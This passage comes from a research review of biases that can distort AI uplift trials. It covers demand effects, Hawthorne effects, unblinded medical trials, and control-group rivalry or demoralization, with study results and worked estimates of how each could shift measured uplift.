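Knowing the hypothesis did not make the treatment effects larger. The only result close to statistical significance was a smaller effect among informed participants in the news experiment, and a repeat of that experiment did not reproduce it.

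They then offered some respondents a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, the effect of describing the nuclear state as a democracy grew by 14 percentage points, and the effect in the welfare experiment grew by 5 points, a borderline result. Respondents recruited through the survey company Qualtrics did not change their answers even for the bonus. Some people can evidently produce a demand effect when paid to, but don't otherwise.

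Inattention may explain much of this. After each experiment, respondents picked its purpose from a list of six or seven. About a third of those who had received no information picked correctly. Explicitly stating the hypothesis raised that share by only 14 percentage points in the rally experiment and 19 points in the first news experiment. Suppose that learning the hypothesis shifts a person's answers by half a standard deviation, but only one in five respondents learns it from the statement. The average then shifts by only a tenth of a standard deviation, which is easy to miss. A participant who spends eight weeks in an uplift trial is much less likely to overlook its purpose.

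Mummolo and Peterson partly address this using respondents who took part in two experiments. They compared those who had correctly guessed the purpose of the first with those who had not. Among people who had received no information about the first experiment, the treatment effect in the second was 6 points larger for those who had guessed correctly, with a standard error of 4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If it were real and entirely due to demand, it would raise an average effect of 18 points to about 21. Mummolo and Peterson then reduced 40 effects from earlier political science experiments by 3 points each. Two lost statistical significance, and four others changed sign, though none of those four had been significant before the reduction.

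*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal et al., 2025) reports a similar result from three preregistered experiments with 2,254 people recruited online. The first used a dictator game, in which a participant decides how much money to share with someone else. The second presented a moral dilemma, and the third tested an exercise meant to change attitudes toward a group. Telling people the hypothesis changed what they thought the study was about, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed their behavior, judgments or attitudes.

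If the participants were evenly divided, each experiment had about 375 people who learned the hypothesis and 375 who did not. That gives each experiment roughly an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. If the true shift were always equal to the average in the meta-analysis, one null result would not be surprising, but three in a row would be. However, the meta-analysis has a prediction interval from −0.46 to 0.89, so many experiments should have true effects close to zero, and the three null results are compatible with it. It is still unexplained why some situations produce demand effects and others don't.

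### Why the results may differ

#### Strength of the cue

Orne suspected that the most powerful cues convey the purpose of a study without making it obvious. A participant who is fully aware of what the experimenter expects may try so hard to be honest that they distort the result in the opposite direction. If so, experiments that announce the hypothesis would underestimate the effect of ordinary cues. *Addressing Demand Artifacts in Psychological Research (and Beyond)* also describes subtle cues that influence participants without the researchers' knowledge. It reports support for such effects in many fields, including clinical psychology, perception research and experimental economics.

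Explicit requests can have larger effects than statements of what the researchers expect. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019) found that participants changed their behavior by an average of 0.13 standard deviations when told what the researchers expected, and by 0.6 when asked to do it as a favor. This doesn't refute Orne, because someone who grants a request isn't being dishonest and has no reason to resist.

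The same request had much less effect in a later study. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, told participants they would do the researchers a favor by taking a higher action than they normally would, or a lower one. The request appeared in red, and the undergraduates also heard it read aloud. Participants then priced lotteries, divided money between an earlier and a later date, and decided how much to give to a food bank. The table shows the average difference between their decisions and those of people who received no request.

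| Participants | Number | Asked to go higher | Asked to go lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 236 | +0.10 SD (borderline) | No significant change |
| Mechanical Turk | 756 | +0.15 SD | −0.08 SD |
| Prolific | 732 | +0.10 SD | −0.10 SD |

Winichakul and colleagues could not say why the Mechanical Turk workers responded less than those in the earlier study. They mention changes in who uses the site, differences in design and better quality controls.

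They also tried to produce misleading results by making opposite requests in the two conditions they were comparing. Among undergraduates who received no request, the food bank received $7.65 more per person when the researchers matched donations dollar for dollar than when they did not. When the researchers asked students whose donations were matched to give less and the other students to give more, the gap was still $6.20. But in the task about dates, where earlier research had found no real effect, opposite requests produced false positives in both online samples.

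An uplift trial may unintentionally create opposite pressures of this kind if participants try to help the researchers by working harder with the AI and holding back without it. The risk of a false positive is greatest when the AI makes no real difference. Small shifts are more likely to reach statistical significance in a large trial because its estimates have less random error. In a trial of 153 people, a combined shift of 0.2 standard deviations would usually not be significant, but it would still bias the estimate.

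#### Type of outcome

The difference between self-report and performance can't fully explain which experiments found an effect. Although anyone can change an answer on a questionnaire, many of the null results come from self-reports, including political opinions, moral judgments and attitudes toward a group.

In the experiments by de Quidt and colleagues, stating an expectation had almost no effect on how hard people worked at an unpaid online task, which is some evidence that effort is hard to shift. But such tasks last minutes and require little skill. None of the experiments that stated a hypothesis outright measured whether people succeeded at something that takes weeks to learn.

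#### Online or in person

Mummolo and Peterson note that, according to older theories, automated experiments are the least likely to produce demand effects because no researcher is there to give cues by tone or expression. Orne and Scheibe found demand effects in the laboratory, as did Nichols and Maner, and the clearest null results came from online experiments.

That pattern is suggestive, but the studies also differed in their tasks, cues and participants. Barabasz and colleagues found no effect in person. The undergraduates in the experiment by Winichakul and colleagues came from a laboratory's usual participant pool but took part online, so comparing them with Mechanical Turk workers provides only weak evidence about the effect of being in a room with a researcher. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive the same cue from a person or on a screen.

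Older publications often lack the details needed to determine this. Klein and his co-authors examined the method sections of experiments in two leading psychology journals and found that they usually gave very little information about what might influence experimenters' expectations or create demand characteristics.

#### Payment

Payment can encourage or discourage a demand effect, depending on what earns the money. A bonus for confirming the hypothesis increased some effects among Mechanical Turk participants. In the lottery and donation tasks, participants made decisions about real money, so pleasing the researchers could cost them some of it. But most of Mummolo and Peterson's respondents had no money at stake in their answers and still did not favor the hypothesis, so a null result does not require a financial penalty.

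In the Active Site trial, neither the hourly wage nor the completion bonus depended on whether participants' cells survived. A control participant who wanted to help the researchers by doing badly, or who had stopped trying, would still have been paid in full as long as she kept attending and finished the protocol.

### What carries over to an uplift trial

Participants can know a hypothesis without acting on it. To show that hypothesis guessing biased an uplift trial, researchers would therefore need evidence that the guess changed how participants behaved. It would not be enough to show that every control participant guessed that the researchers expected the AI group to do better.

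Even a small demand effect could matter, though. Active Site planned its trial around success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it, a gap of 21.6 percentage points. Suppose success depends on an underlying level of performance that follows a bell curve, and demand shifts each group by 0.1 standard deviations, about as much as the requests for a favor shifted people's decisions. If the AI group improves and the control group gets worse, the rates become 44.3% and 16.2%, and the gap grows to 28 points. If the shifts go the other way, the rates become 36.6% and 21.6%, and the gap shrinks to 15 points. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has shown that demand can affect success at culturing cells as much as it affects donations to a food bank.

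The null results from online surveys are less reassuring for uplift trials than their size suggests. A respondent who reads one article about a rally usually doesn't know that other people are reading a different version. Unless the researchers explain the design, she has to work it out before she can help confirm the hypothesis. In an uplift trial everyone knows the design, so anyone who wants to help or interfere can easily work out how.

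Economists are generally the least worried about demand effects. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that the potential impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to handle it. But good design in experimental economics often means hiding the hypothesis, describing choices in abstract terms and paying people according to their decisions. An uplift trial can pay participants for performance, but it can't easily hide from them whether they have a chatbot.

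A long uplift trial could weaken a demand effect or strengthen it. Someone who would do a researcher a favor for five minutes may not keep it up for eight weeks, especially when the work is difficult and she also wants to learn from it. But a long trial also gives her more cues about the hypothesis. Orne remarked that even the dullest student who takes the same test before and after a treatment will realize that the experimenter expects a change. Nora answers the same questions about language models twice and can discuss them with other participants in between.

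These experiments also can't show how people react to going without something they wanted, as Nora may have wanted the AI. Presumably few of Orne and Scheibe's control participants minded not having a panic button.

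## Studies of people who know they are observed

The Hawthorne effect is a change in behavior caused by knowing that one is being studied. It is named after a factory whose records don't support the popular story that output rose every time experimenters changed anything. Later studies have found that observation strongly affects some behaviors, such as hand washing, and has little or no measurable effect on others.

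### What happened at the Hawthorne plant

In 1924 a committee of the National Research Council began experiments at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant near Chicago to find out whether better lighting made workers more productive. Levitt and List (2009) report in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* that the experimenters varied the artificial light in three departments, where women assembled telephone switches and wound wire coils, and recorded their output. From 1926 they changed the light in only one of the three rooms. Near the end they taped over its windows and lowered the light in steps from 11.5 foot-candles to 1.4, a level they kept for a single day. They told the workers about each change.

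The lighting experiments ended in 1927. A second series tested changes in rest breaks and working hours and ran until 1932. The Harvard professor Elton Mayo became its best-known interpreter.

Textbooks later claimed that output had risen with every change in the lighting, and had kept rising even when the experimenters restored the original poor light. Nobody had formally analyzed the lighting data, and experts believed the data had been destroyed. Levitt and List found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston, and call the usual descriptions of the data "entirely fictional".

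The experimenters altered the lights on Sundays, when the plant was closed, so every change took effect on a Monday. Output rose on those Mondays because it was always very low on Saturdays, but it rose just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same.

The first year's results are closer to the legend. Output rose to about 10% above its starting level in all three rooms, then fell when the experiments paused for the summer. But in the second round, output also rose in the two rooms that had left the experiment, and the following summer it fell in all three, so the summer declines were probably seasonal.

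Levitt and List found weak evidence of an effect. After they adjusted for light, weather and long-term trends, output was 3–4% higher during the experiments than before them. This estimate comes mainly from comparing the first room with the other two, and it disappears with stricter controls for month and room. Output in the first room may have been rising for some other reason. Workers also responded more to artificial light, which they knew the experimenters controlled, than to daylight, but a typical change in artificial light raised output by less than 1%.

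### Systematic reviews

For *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014) searched 22 databases for studies designed to measure the effect. They found 19, 18 of them from health research. Eight were randomized trials, five were experiments with weaker methods of forming the groups, and six were observational studies. In some, researchers watched people or told them about the study, while in others people only answered questions about their behavior.

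Fourteen of the studies had a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone voted or took a screening test. McCambridge and colleagues combined these as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect and a ratio above 1 means taking part in research made the outcome more likely. The last column of the table converts each ratio into its effect on an outcome that 40% of people would otherwise have.

| Type of study | Studies combined | Odds ratio | 40% would become |
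|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | 5 | 1.06 | 41.4% |
| Weaker experiments | 5 | 1.07 | 41.6% |
| Observational studies | 4 | 1.29 | 46.2% |
| All | 14 | 1.17 | 43.8% |

The confidence interval for the randomized trials runs from 0.98 to 1.14, so the trials are compatible with no effect. The overall average means little, because about 93% of the variation between the studies reflects real differences rather than chance. In Sweden, 95% of people interviewed before an election voted, compared with 93% of those interviewed afterward. In a dental clinic, adolescents who believed they were in an experiment had much less plaque than those receiving ordinary care, but each group had only 20 people, and the first group may also have expected the treatment to work.

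McCambridge and colleagues conclude that there is no single Hawthorne effect. Twelve of the 19 studies found some statistically significant effect, but the reviewers could not say what caused these effects or when to expect them. They recommend that researchers explain what they mean by "Hawthorne effect" whenever they use the term, and suggest "research participation effects" as a broader name. *Research participation effects* (McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne, 2014) develops that idea. The broader name suits uplift trials because participants sign forms, take training and fill in questionnaires as well as working in front of observers.

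Two of the 19 studies are especially relevant because they measured skilled work. In one, 149 academic peer reviewers knew they were in a study and 316 did not, and the quality of their reviews did not differ. In the other, obstetricians' estimates of the weight of unborn babies were within 10% of the birth weight in 68.5% of cases when they knew about the study and in 67.9% of cases from an earlier period. But with 187 cases in each period, this study could easily have missed an effect of several percentage points.

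McCambridge also led the 2012 review *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings*, which looked for studies of how knowing about the research changes what participants do outside the laboratory. The search found 3,505 references, but only seven studies were suitable, and only one of those was an experiment designed to test the question.

The two oldest studies found an effect. Productivity rose briefly among 73 furniture workers after they learned researchers were studying them, and three of four kinds of behavior changed among 14 young offenders who knew someone was observing them. Three newer studies, each within a randomized trial, found none. In one, 77 students reported drinking the same amount in the trial as in an apparently unrelated survey. In the other two, students wrote down what they thought the trial was about, and those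 who guessed its purpose did not report eating differently from those who didn't.

The reviewers concluded that the studies were too few and too weak to show much. They also excluded test performance and skill learning, because they wanted behavior that participants could change at will. Uplift trials usually measure the excluded outcomes, so the review is more relevant to whether Nora would skip her break than to whether her cells would survive.

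A later review, *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022), combined 15 newer studies and found an odds ratio of 1.41. The odds ratio was 1.79 in the seven studies with weaker evidence but only 1.04 in the eight with stronger evidence (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.09), so weak designs may have exaggerated the effect. Two of the studies, for example, compared people who agreed to take part in research with people who refused, and those groups may have differed from the start.

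### Measurements with and without an observer

Studies of hand hygiene in hospitals provide some of the clearest evidence that people act differently when they know they are observed. Staff already know how to clean their hands, so they can do it more often as soon as an observer arrives. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (2018) compares 3,047 matched pairs of open and secret observations in one hospital. Staff cleaned their hands on 78% of the occasions that called for it when they knew someone was watching and on 55% when they did not. The gap was 30 percentage points for nurses and 11 for physicians. Most of the open observers were nurses and most of the secret ones were medical students, so differences in how the observers judged what they saw may explain part of the gap.

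*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* (2022) reports that electronic sensors in an intensive care unit in São Paulo recorded hand hygiene compliance of 71% while a human observer was present and 40% when none was.

*Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations as a method for measuring and improving adherence* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026) reports on a German intensive care unit where dispensers recorded every use. A student openly observed staff in ten sessions and found that they followed hand antisepsis rules 70% of the time. Rahe and colleagues estimate from the dispenser data that the rate without an observer was about 53%, but the averages they report, 3.9 uses per patient per hour with the observer and 2.6 without her, imply a rate closer to 47%. Use returned to its usual level as soon as each session ended. A well-known hygiene specialist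 had recorded rates of 80–85% in the same unit, which suggests that staff react more strongly to an observer with authority.

The effect can also fade while the observer is still in the room. Leonard and Masatu (2006), in *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect*, studied clinicians in the Arusha region of Tanzania by interviewing patients who had seen them before and after a research team arrived. Patient-reported quality of care rose by 13 percentage points when the team arrived, then fell steadily and was close to its earlier level by the 10th to 15th consultation.

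For *Using the Hawthorne Effect to Examine the Gap Between a Doctor's Best …*, Leonard and Masatu (2008) interviewed 320 patients at 11 clinics and observed 12 doctors. Quality of care did not change among unobserved doctors at the same clinics, so the team's presence in the building was not enough to change it. Doctors in government clinics improved most. Leonard and Masatu think this is because these doctors normally worked furthest below their ability, while doctors already doing their best had no room to improve. Being observed can lead people to use more of the skill they already have, but it will not teach Nora to culture cells.

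Extra effort in front of an observer doesn't necessarily improve results. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2010), in *The Impact of Diagnostic Feedback to Teachers on Student Learning*, studied 100 schools in Andhra Pradesh, India, that received an extra test, written feedback on the results and about one classroom visit a month. At the end of the year, observers saw teachers in these schools working harder than teachers in comparison schools, but their students scored no better on tests. David Evans, an economist at the World Bank, points out that the teachers behaved in much the same way as teachers in another group of schools that paid bonuses for good test results. Students in the bonus schools did learn more, but researchers who relied on classroom observation would have missed the difference.

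### When observation biases the measured uplift

If researchers watch both groups equally and both react equally, both success rates shift but the difference between them stays the same. Leurent, Reyburn and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring patient care through health facility exit interviews*, checked whether this happened in a trial of ways to train Tanzanian health workers to diagnose malaria. Interviewers waited outside the clinics two days a week, on days that varied, so the researchers could compare the clinics' own records from those days with records from other days.

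Health workers seemed to follow the guidelines slightly better on interview days. The odds that they recorded a malaria test result were 11% higher, and the odds that they prescribed malaria drugs without a recorded result were 27% lower, though neither difference was quite statistically significant. Leurent and colleagues found no sign that the interviews affected the trial's groups differently, but with only 18 clinics they could have missed a moderate difference.

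Observing both groups equally can still affect them differently. If control participants would normally give up sooner, being observed can increase their effort more, and the measured uplift will be too small. But extra effort may increase success more for participants with AI. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds 20% of the time with AI and 5% of the time without it, and being observed leads everyone to make two independent attempts instead of one. The success rates rise to 36% and about 10%, so the uplift grows from 15 percentage points to 26.

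The risk is greater when one group receives more attention than the other. McCarney, Warner and colleagues (2007), in *The Hawthorne Effect*, measured the effect of additional attention alone. They gave 176 people with dementia either the herbal supplement ginkgo or a placebo, and separately randomized them to two or four assessment visits over six months. Ginkgo did no better than the placebo, but people with four visits scored 2 points better on a 70-point test of mental ability than those with two (confidence interval 0.1 to 3.9). That difference is about as large as the benefit trials have reported for standard dementia drugs.

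If the ginkgo group had received four visits and the placebo group two, a useless supplement could have looked as effective as a real drug. McCarney and colleagues doubt that the visits improved people's thinking. Practice may have raised their test scores, although the researchers changed the word lists each time. People who had more visits rated their quality of life lower, so extra attention does not improve every outcome.

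Researchers running an uplift trial could easily give one group more attention without intending to. They might read the AI group's conversations but not the control group's searches, or check control participants more often to make sure they are not using a chatbot. They might also encourage the AI group to keep going by helping them with technical problems. In the Maryland tutor trial, the weekly usage emails reminded instructors in the AI group of the study.

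Asking participants questions can also change their behavior. In one small trial that McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne reviewed, 11 of 123 men who completed a questionnaire about prostate cancer testing went on to have the test, compared with 2 of 126 who did not. The reviewers suggest that questions may make people consider something they had not thought about before. If researchers asked the AI group every day whether they had checked the model's answers, participants might start checking them more often. They would then make fewer mistakes from over-reliance than people using the same model at home, and the trial would overstate the uplift.

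### Novelty and the length of a trial

People may also behave differently because something is new to them. Both groups in an uplift trial have to get used to the observers, but only the AI group has to get used to the AI. Its members might explore an unfamiliar model with enthusiasm, which would make an early estimate of uplift too high. They might also lose time learning to use it, which would make the estimate too low. Neither reaction is likely to be strong in someone who already uses a similar chatbot every day.

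A two-hour uplift trial may end before participants stop reacting to the observer. Berkhout and colleagues cite a study in which hospital staff began cleaning their hands more often 14 minutes after an observer appeared, and more often still after 50 minutes. They conclude that the effect tends to decline in long studies as the research becomes routine, which should help an eight-week trial.

The effect of being observed does not always decline over time. Leurent and colleagues compared three periods over about a year. The odds of recording a malaria test were 20% higher on interview days in the first period, 24% lower in the second and 62% higher in the third. The interviewers came on varying days and announced themselves each time, which may have kept health workers from getting used to them. Unexpected inspections or new questionnaires could likewise keep participants in an uplift trial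 from getting used to observation.

Evans recommends observing people for longer and giving more weight to later observations. This works well for a doctor who sees one patient after another. It is harder to apply to the Active Site trial, where the main result was whether participants had completed three core tasks by the end. Someone who worked unusually hard in the first week might have completed a task then, and researchers can't remove that success from the final count.

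Behavior also changes over time for reasons unrelated to observation, such as learning, fatigue or harder tasks. At Hawthorne, output in the first room peaked months after the lighting experiments had ended.

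## Evidence from medical and educational trials without blinding

Researchers can observe both groups in a trial equally, but without any blinding, everyone knows which group gets the treatment. Medical researchers have estimated that this knowledge can make a treatment look much better than it is when patients rate their own symptoms and the control group gets nothing. There is little sign of bias when a blinded observer measures the outcome, though those estimates are imprecise. The evidence that control participants compete with the treated group or give up is weaker than one would expect for such familiar ideas.

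### Blinded and unblinded patients in one trial

The most direct method is to run a blinded and an unblinded version of the same trial side by side, and let chance decide which version each patient joins. A trial of the herbal remedy echinacea did this with 719 people who had colds. Some took a capsule without knowing whether it contained echinacea or a placebo. Others knew that they were getting echinacea, or knew that they were getting nothing. Each version gives an estimate of the benefit, and the difference between the two estimates is the bias from not blinding patients:

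bias = (treated − control, among patients who knew) − (treated − control, among patients who did not)

In *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials*, Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues (2014) found 12 trials that allow this calculation, with 3,869 patients in total. Only two of them had all four groups. The other ten, all of acupuncture, had three groups: real acupuncture, fake acupuncture and no treatment. The researchers told patients that they were comparing two kinds of acupuncture with no treatment, and did not mention that one kind was fake. Patients who got real acupuncture therefore knew that they were being treated, but not that others were getting a placebo, so they count as the treated group in both halves of the formula. Their result cancels out:

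bias = (real − none) − (real − fake) = fake − none

Lack of blinding exaggerated the benefit that patients reported by an average of 0.56 standard deviations, and the bias ranged from 0.12 to 1.06 in individual trials. At the average bias, a treatment with a true benefit of 0.5 standard deviations would appear more than twice as effective as it was.

| Comparison | Trials | Exaggeration (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
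|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' own reports, all trials | 12 | 0.56 | 0.41 to 0.71 |
| Patients' own reports, acupuncture | 10 | 0.63 | 0.49 to 0.77 |
| Patients' own reports, echinacea and distant healing | 2 | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |
| Measurements by a blinded observer | 1 | 0.02 | −0.18 to 0.22 |

Acupuncture may raise expectations more than a capsule does, because patients usually see a practitioner repeatedly and feel the needles. But the acupuncture trials all had three groups and the other two trials had four, so the difference could also come from the trial design.

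The three-group design also can't show why patients who got fake acupuncture reported feeling better than those who got nothing. They may have felt better because they believed in the treatment, or they may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Hróbjartsson and colleagues consider these the main causes. The untreated patients may also have reported worse symptoms because they were disappointed, which would increase the difference.

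The last row of the table, from a trial of 560 people with osteoarthritis, is the most relevant to uplift trials. A blinded observer timed how quickly patients could get up and walk. Patients can do better on such a test by trying harder, yet those who knew they had received nothing were not measurably slower. This is mildly reassuring about effort in uplift trials, although the test takes only a few seconds of effort and an uplift trial can involve eight weeks of laboratory work.

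Uplift trials often also collect self-reports, such as the Active Site participants' ratings of their effort and frustration. These ratings resemble symptom reports, so knowledge of group assignments could bias them much more than it biases the count of living cells.

### Comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones

Few trials randomly assign patients to be blinded or not, so most researchers compare existing trials. They find meta-analyses that include both blinded and unblinded trials of the same treatment, compare the two kinds of trial within each one, and average the differences across meta-analyses.

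Researchers usually compare unblinded and blinded trials using a ratio of odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides the treated group's odds by the control group's. Suppose the event is bad, so an odds ratio below 1 means the treatment helps. If unblinded trials give an odds ratio of 0.60 and blinded trials give 0.75, dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of odds ratios of 0.80. A value below 1 means the treatment looks better in the unblinded trials.

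The largest study of this kind is MetaBLIND, which Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) report in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. They screened 1,042 Cochrane reviews of medical evidence and analyzed 142 meta-analyses containing 1,153 trials. They determined who in each trial knew the group assignments, and contacted some of the researchers when the published reports were unclear. Earlier studies had mostly compared trials described as "double blind" with all others.

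| Who knew the groups | Who determined the outcome | Meta-analyses (trials) | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Patients | 18 (132) | 0.91 | 0.61 to 1.34 |
| Patients | Blinded observers | 14 (95) | 0.98 | 0.69 to 1.39 |
| Healthcare providers | Providers, through decisions such as readmission | 29 (173) | 1.01 | 0.84 to 1.19 |
| Healthcare providers | Blinded observers or patients | 13 (91) | 0.97 | 0.64 to 1.45 |
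| Assessors | The assessors, using judgment | 46 (397) | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |

All five ratios are close to 1, so Moustgaard and colleagues found no evidence that lack of blinding changes results on average. Adjusting for trial size, missing data or how well researchers had concealed upcoming assignments made little difference. The finding surprised them, and they still recommend blinding wherever feasible.

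The lack of evidence for a difference does not rule out substantial bias, however, because the credible intervals are wide. The second row resembles an uplift trial in which participants know their group but assessors don't. At Active Site's planned success rates (40.4% with AI and 18.8% without), and assuming the control group's rate stayed the same, a bias at one end of that row's interval would shrink the measured gap from 21.6 percentage points to 14, and a bias at the other end would widen it to 31.

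Other comparisons between trials have found a small exaggeration of benefits. In *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials*, Saltaji, Armijo-Olivo and colleagues (2018) examined 540 trials of oral health treatments and found that estimated benefits were 0.12 standard deviations larger in trials with inadequate patient blinding (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.23).

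*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviews 47 studies of blinding. Four of them, covering 1,011 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, addressed patient blinding and gave a combined ratio of 0.85 (0.76 to 0.96). Pitre and colleagues rate this evidence as low-certainty because nearly all of the 47 studies had a high risk of bias. They also note that lack of blinding may exaggerate benefits in some trials and hide them in others, in which case an average near 1 could conceal large errors in both directions.

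### Why the two methods disagree

A standard formula converts MetaBLIND's ratio of 0.91 for patients' own reports into an exaggeration of about 0.05 standard deviations, with a credible interval from an exaggeration of 0.27 to an understatement of 0.16. This interval does not overlap the interval of 0.41 to 0.71 from the 12 trials that randomized blinding, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two estimates.

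The treatments were very different. Ten of the 12 trials tested acupuncture, but only one of the 18 meta-analyses in the first row of the MetaBLIND table covered complementary or alternative medicine. MetaBLIND's estimate is compatible with the 0.17 for echinacea and distant healing.

The effect of not blinding a trial may also depend on what the control group receives. Unblinded controls in the acupuncture trials got nothing, but in six of those 18 meta-analyses the control group got another active treatment. A patient who knows she is getting a standard drug has less reason to feel deprived. *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs in schizophrenia biased?*, a 2024 analysis, suggests that blinding could matter more when the alternative is a placebo or no treatment. Control participants in most uplift trials are closer to the untreated acupuncture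 patients, because they don't get the AI being tested.

The outcomes also differed, as 68 of the 132 trials in the first row tested how well people recalled information. People can exaggerate how well they feel much more easily than they can recall a fact they never learned. Those trials are therefore a poor guide for doctors interested in symptoms, but they are more relevant to uplift trials, which also test what people can do. MetaBLIND had too few suitable comparisons to settle the matter. In 17 of the 18 meta-analyses, either the blinded or the unblinded side had at most two trials, so a chance difference between a few trials could look like an effect of blinding.

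Comparisons between trials can also be confounded, because researchers who blind their trials tend to do other things differently. In MetaBLIND, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of adequately concealing upcoming assignments. Such differences would usually make lack of blinding look more harmful than it is. But unblinded trials may also be more likely to test treatments under everyday conditions, with a wide range of patients who don't always follow instructions. If treatments work less well under those conditions, the smaller benefit could hide exaggeration caused by lack of blinding.

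Blinding may even affect who takes part in a trial. Researchers in Estonia ran a blinded and an unblinded trial of hormone therapy in parallel, with the same target population. *Results from a blind and a non-blind randomised trial run in parallel* concludes that the women in the two trials may still have differed.

Some problems make any real bias look smaller than it is. Published reports often don't say clearly who knew which treatment each patient was getting, so researchers may misclassify a trial. Patients in a supposedly blinded trial may work out what they are getting. MetaBLIND also could not include topics on which every trial is blinded, which may be the topics where blinding matters most.

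A newer review adds little new evidence to the dispute. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, surveyed 41 studies and report a ratio of 0.36 (0.28 to 0.48) for unblinded patients who report their own outcomes. The result of Hróbjartsson and colleagues converts to the same ratio, exp(−0.56 × π/√3) = 0.36, with the same confidence interval. The newer figure therefore almost certainly comes from the same 12 trials, expressed on a different scale.

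Researchers can also ask patients in a blinded trial which treatment they think they received, and compare those who guessed correctly with the rest. Gevers‐Montoro, Muñoz Laguna and colleagues did this in a trial of spinal manipulation (*Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?*) and found much larger effects among participants who guessed correctly. But patients on the placebo may have guessed correctly because they did not improve, in which case their results caused their guesses rather than the other way round.

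The trials that randomized who was blinded are better evidence of cause, but they cover a narrow range of treatments, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues are skeptical of using the trials' average to correct other trials. The two methods agree better on outcomes measured by a blinded observer, where both give estimates close to zero. Neither estimate is precise enough to rule out a bias large enough to matter in a decision about releasing a model.

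### Control participants who compete

The John Henry effect is named after an American folk hero, a railroad worker who raced a steam drill and won, but worked so hard that he died. Gary Saretsky applied the name to control groups in a 1972 paper about an experiment in US schools.

The experiment tested performance contracting, in which a school hires a private company to teach and pays it according to students' progress. A 1971 column published by the Shanker Institute gives the example of a company that receives $100 for each student who makes a year's reading progress in one semester, and nothing for the others. Early reports of success led the Office of Economic Opportunity, the federal antipoverty agency, to set up a large trial. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the federal government's auditor, evaluated the experiment, partly because of its potential impact on education.

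Students taught by the companies did no better than students in the control schools. Saretsky proposed that the control teachers had worked unusually hard. David McKenzie, an economist at the World Bank, reviews Saretsky's evidence in *Are John Henry Effects as Apocryphal as their Eponym?* Math scores in the control schools were considerably higher in the year of the experiment than in the two years before, and in interviews, project directors described the control teachers as "out to show that they could do a better job than those outsiders".

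This is weak evidence. McKenzie points out that other reforms or an unusually able group of students could have raised the scores. If officials had chosen the schools because of recent poor results, scores would also have tended to recover without extra effort. The interviews suggest that teachers wanted to win, but not that trying harder made their students learn more. Rivalry is also a convenient explanation for a disappointing result, because the groups would show the same lack of difference whether the program didn't work or rivalry hid its benefit.

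Saretsky developed the idea in *The John Henry Effect* (1975), which describes four evaluations where he believed it had occurred. He drew on the theory of demand characteristics, but his explanation is that control participants may behave unusually if they think an innovation threatens their jobs, pay, status or usual ways of working.

If he is right, rivalry should depend on who is in the control group. A student like Nora loses nothing if beginners culture cells better with AI, but a professional programmer or biologist might well want to show that AI is unnecessary. Rivalry in a trial of professionals would therefore be weak evidence of how beginners in a misuse trial behave.

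### Control participants who give up

Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell named resentful demoralization in their 1979 textbook *Quasi-Experimentation* and listed it among the threats to a study's validity. Researchers can use such a list to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how often a threat occurs or how large its effect is. The list has had a long influence, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* takes its framework from a 2002 successor that Cook and Campbell wrote with William Shadish.

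McKenzie discusses two US programs that other economists have cited as evidence of demoralization. In an Alabama program for homeless people who used drugs, cocaine relapse in the control group rose by 11% during the trial. A Baltimore program offered unemployed young people a year of tutoring and job search training, and some who were not selected reportedly became discouraged and stayed on welfare longer. The control group's behavior alone does not show that losing the draw was responsible in either case. Relapse might have risen without any trial, and the people in Baltimore might have stayed on welfare longer simply because they had no help finding work.

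McKenzie concludes that if these are the best examples after 30 years, such reactions are mostly unimportant. He thinks researchers overestimate how much their programs matter to people, who apply for many jobs, loans and benefits and soon get over one disappointment. He makes an exception for programs that could change someone's life and acknowledges that few researchers have tried to measure the effect.

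McKenzie's argument applies only partly to uplift trials. Losing access to a chatbot for eight weeks is unlikely to upset participants much. But McKenzie describes people who return to their ordinary lives and may not know they are in a control group, whereas Nora repeatedly returns to the laboratory to do difficult work without the tool, knowing that people in the next room have it.

The trials that randomized blinding provide better evidence, because they compare control patients who knew they were getting nothing with control patients who did not know. In the ten trials that lasted more than two weeks, about 7% of the controls who knew dropped out, compared with 4% of those who did not know. The risk ratio was 1.79 (1.18 to 2.70). The controls who knew may have dropped out more often because they were disappointed, or because patients who receive no treatment have less reason to stay in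 touch with the researchers.

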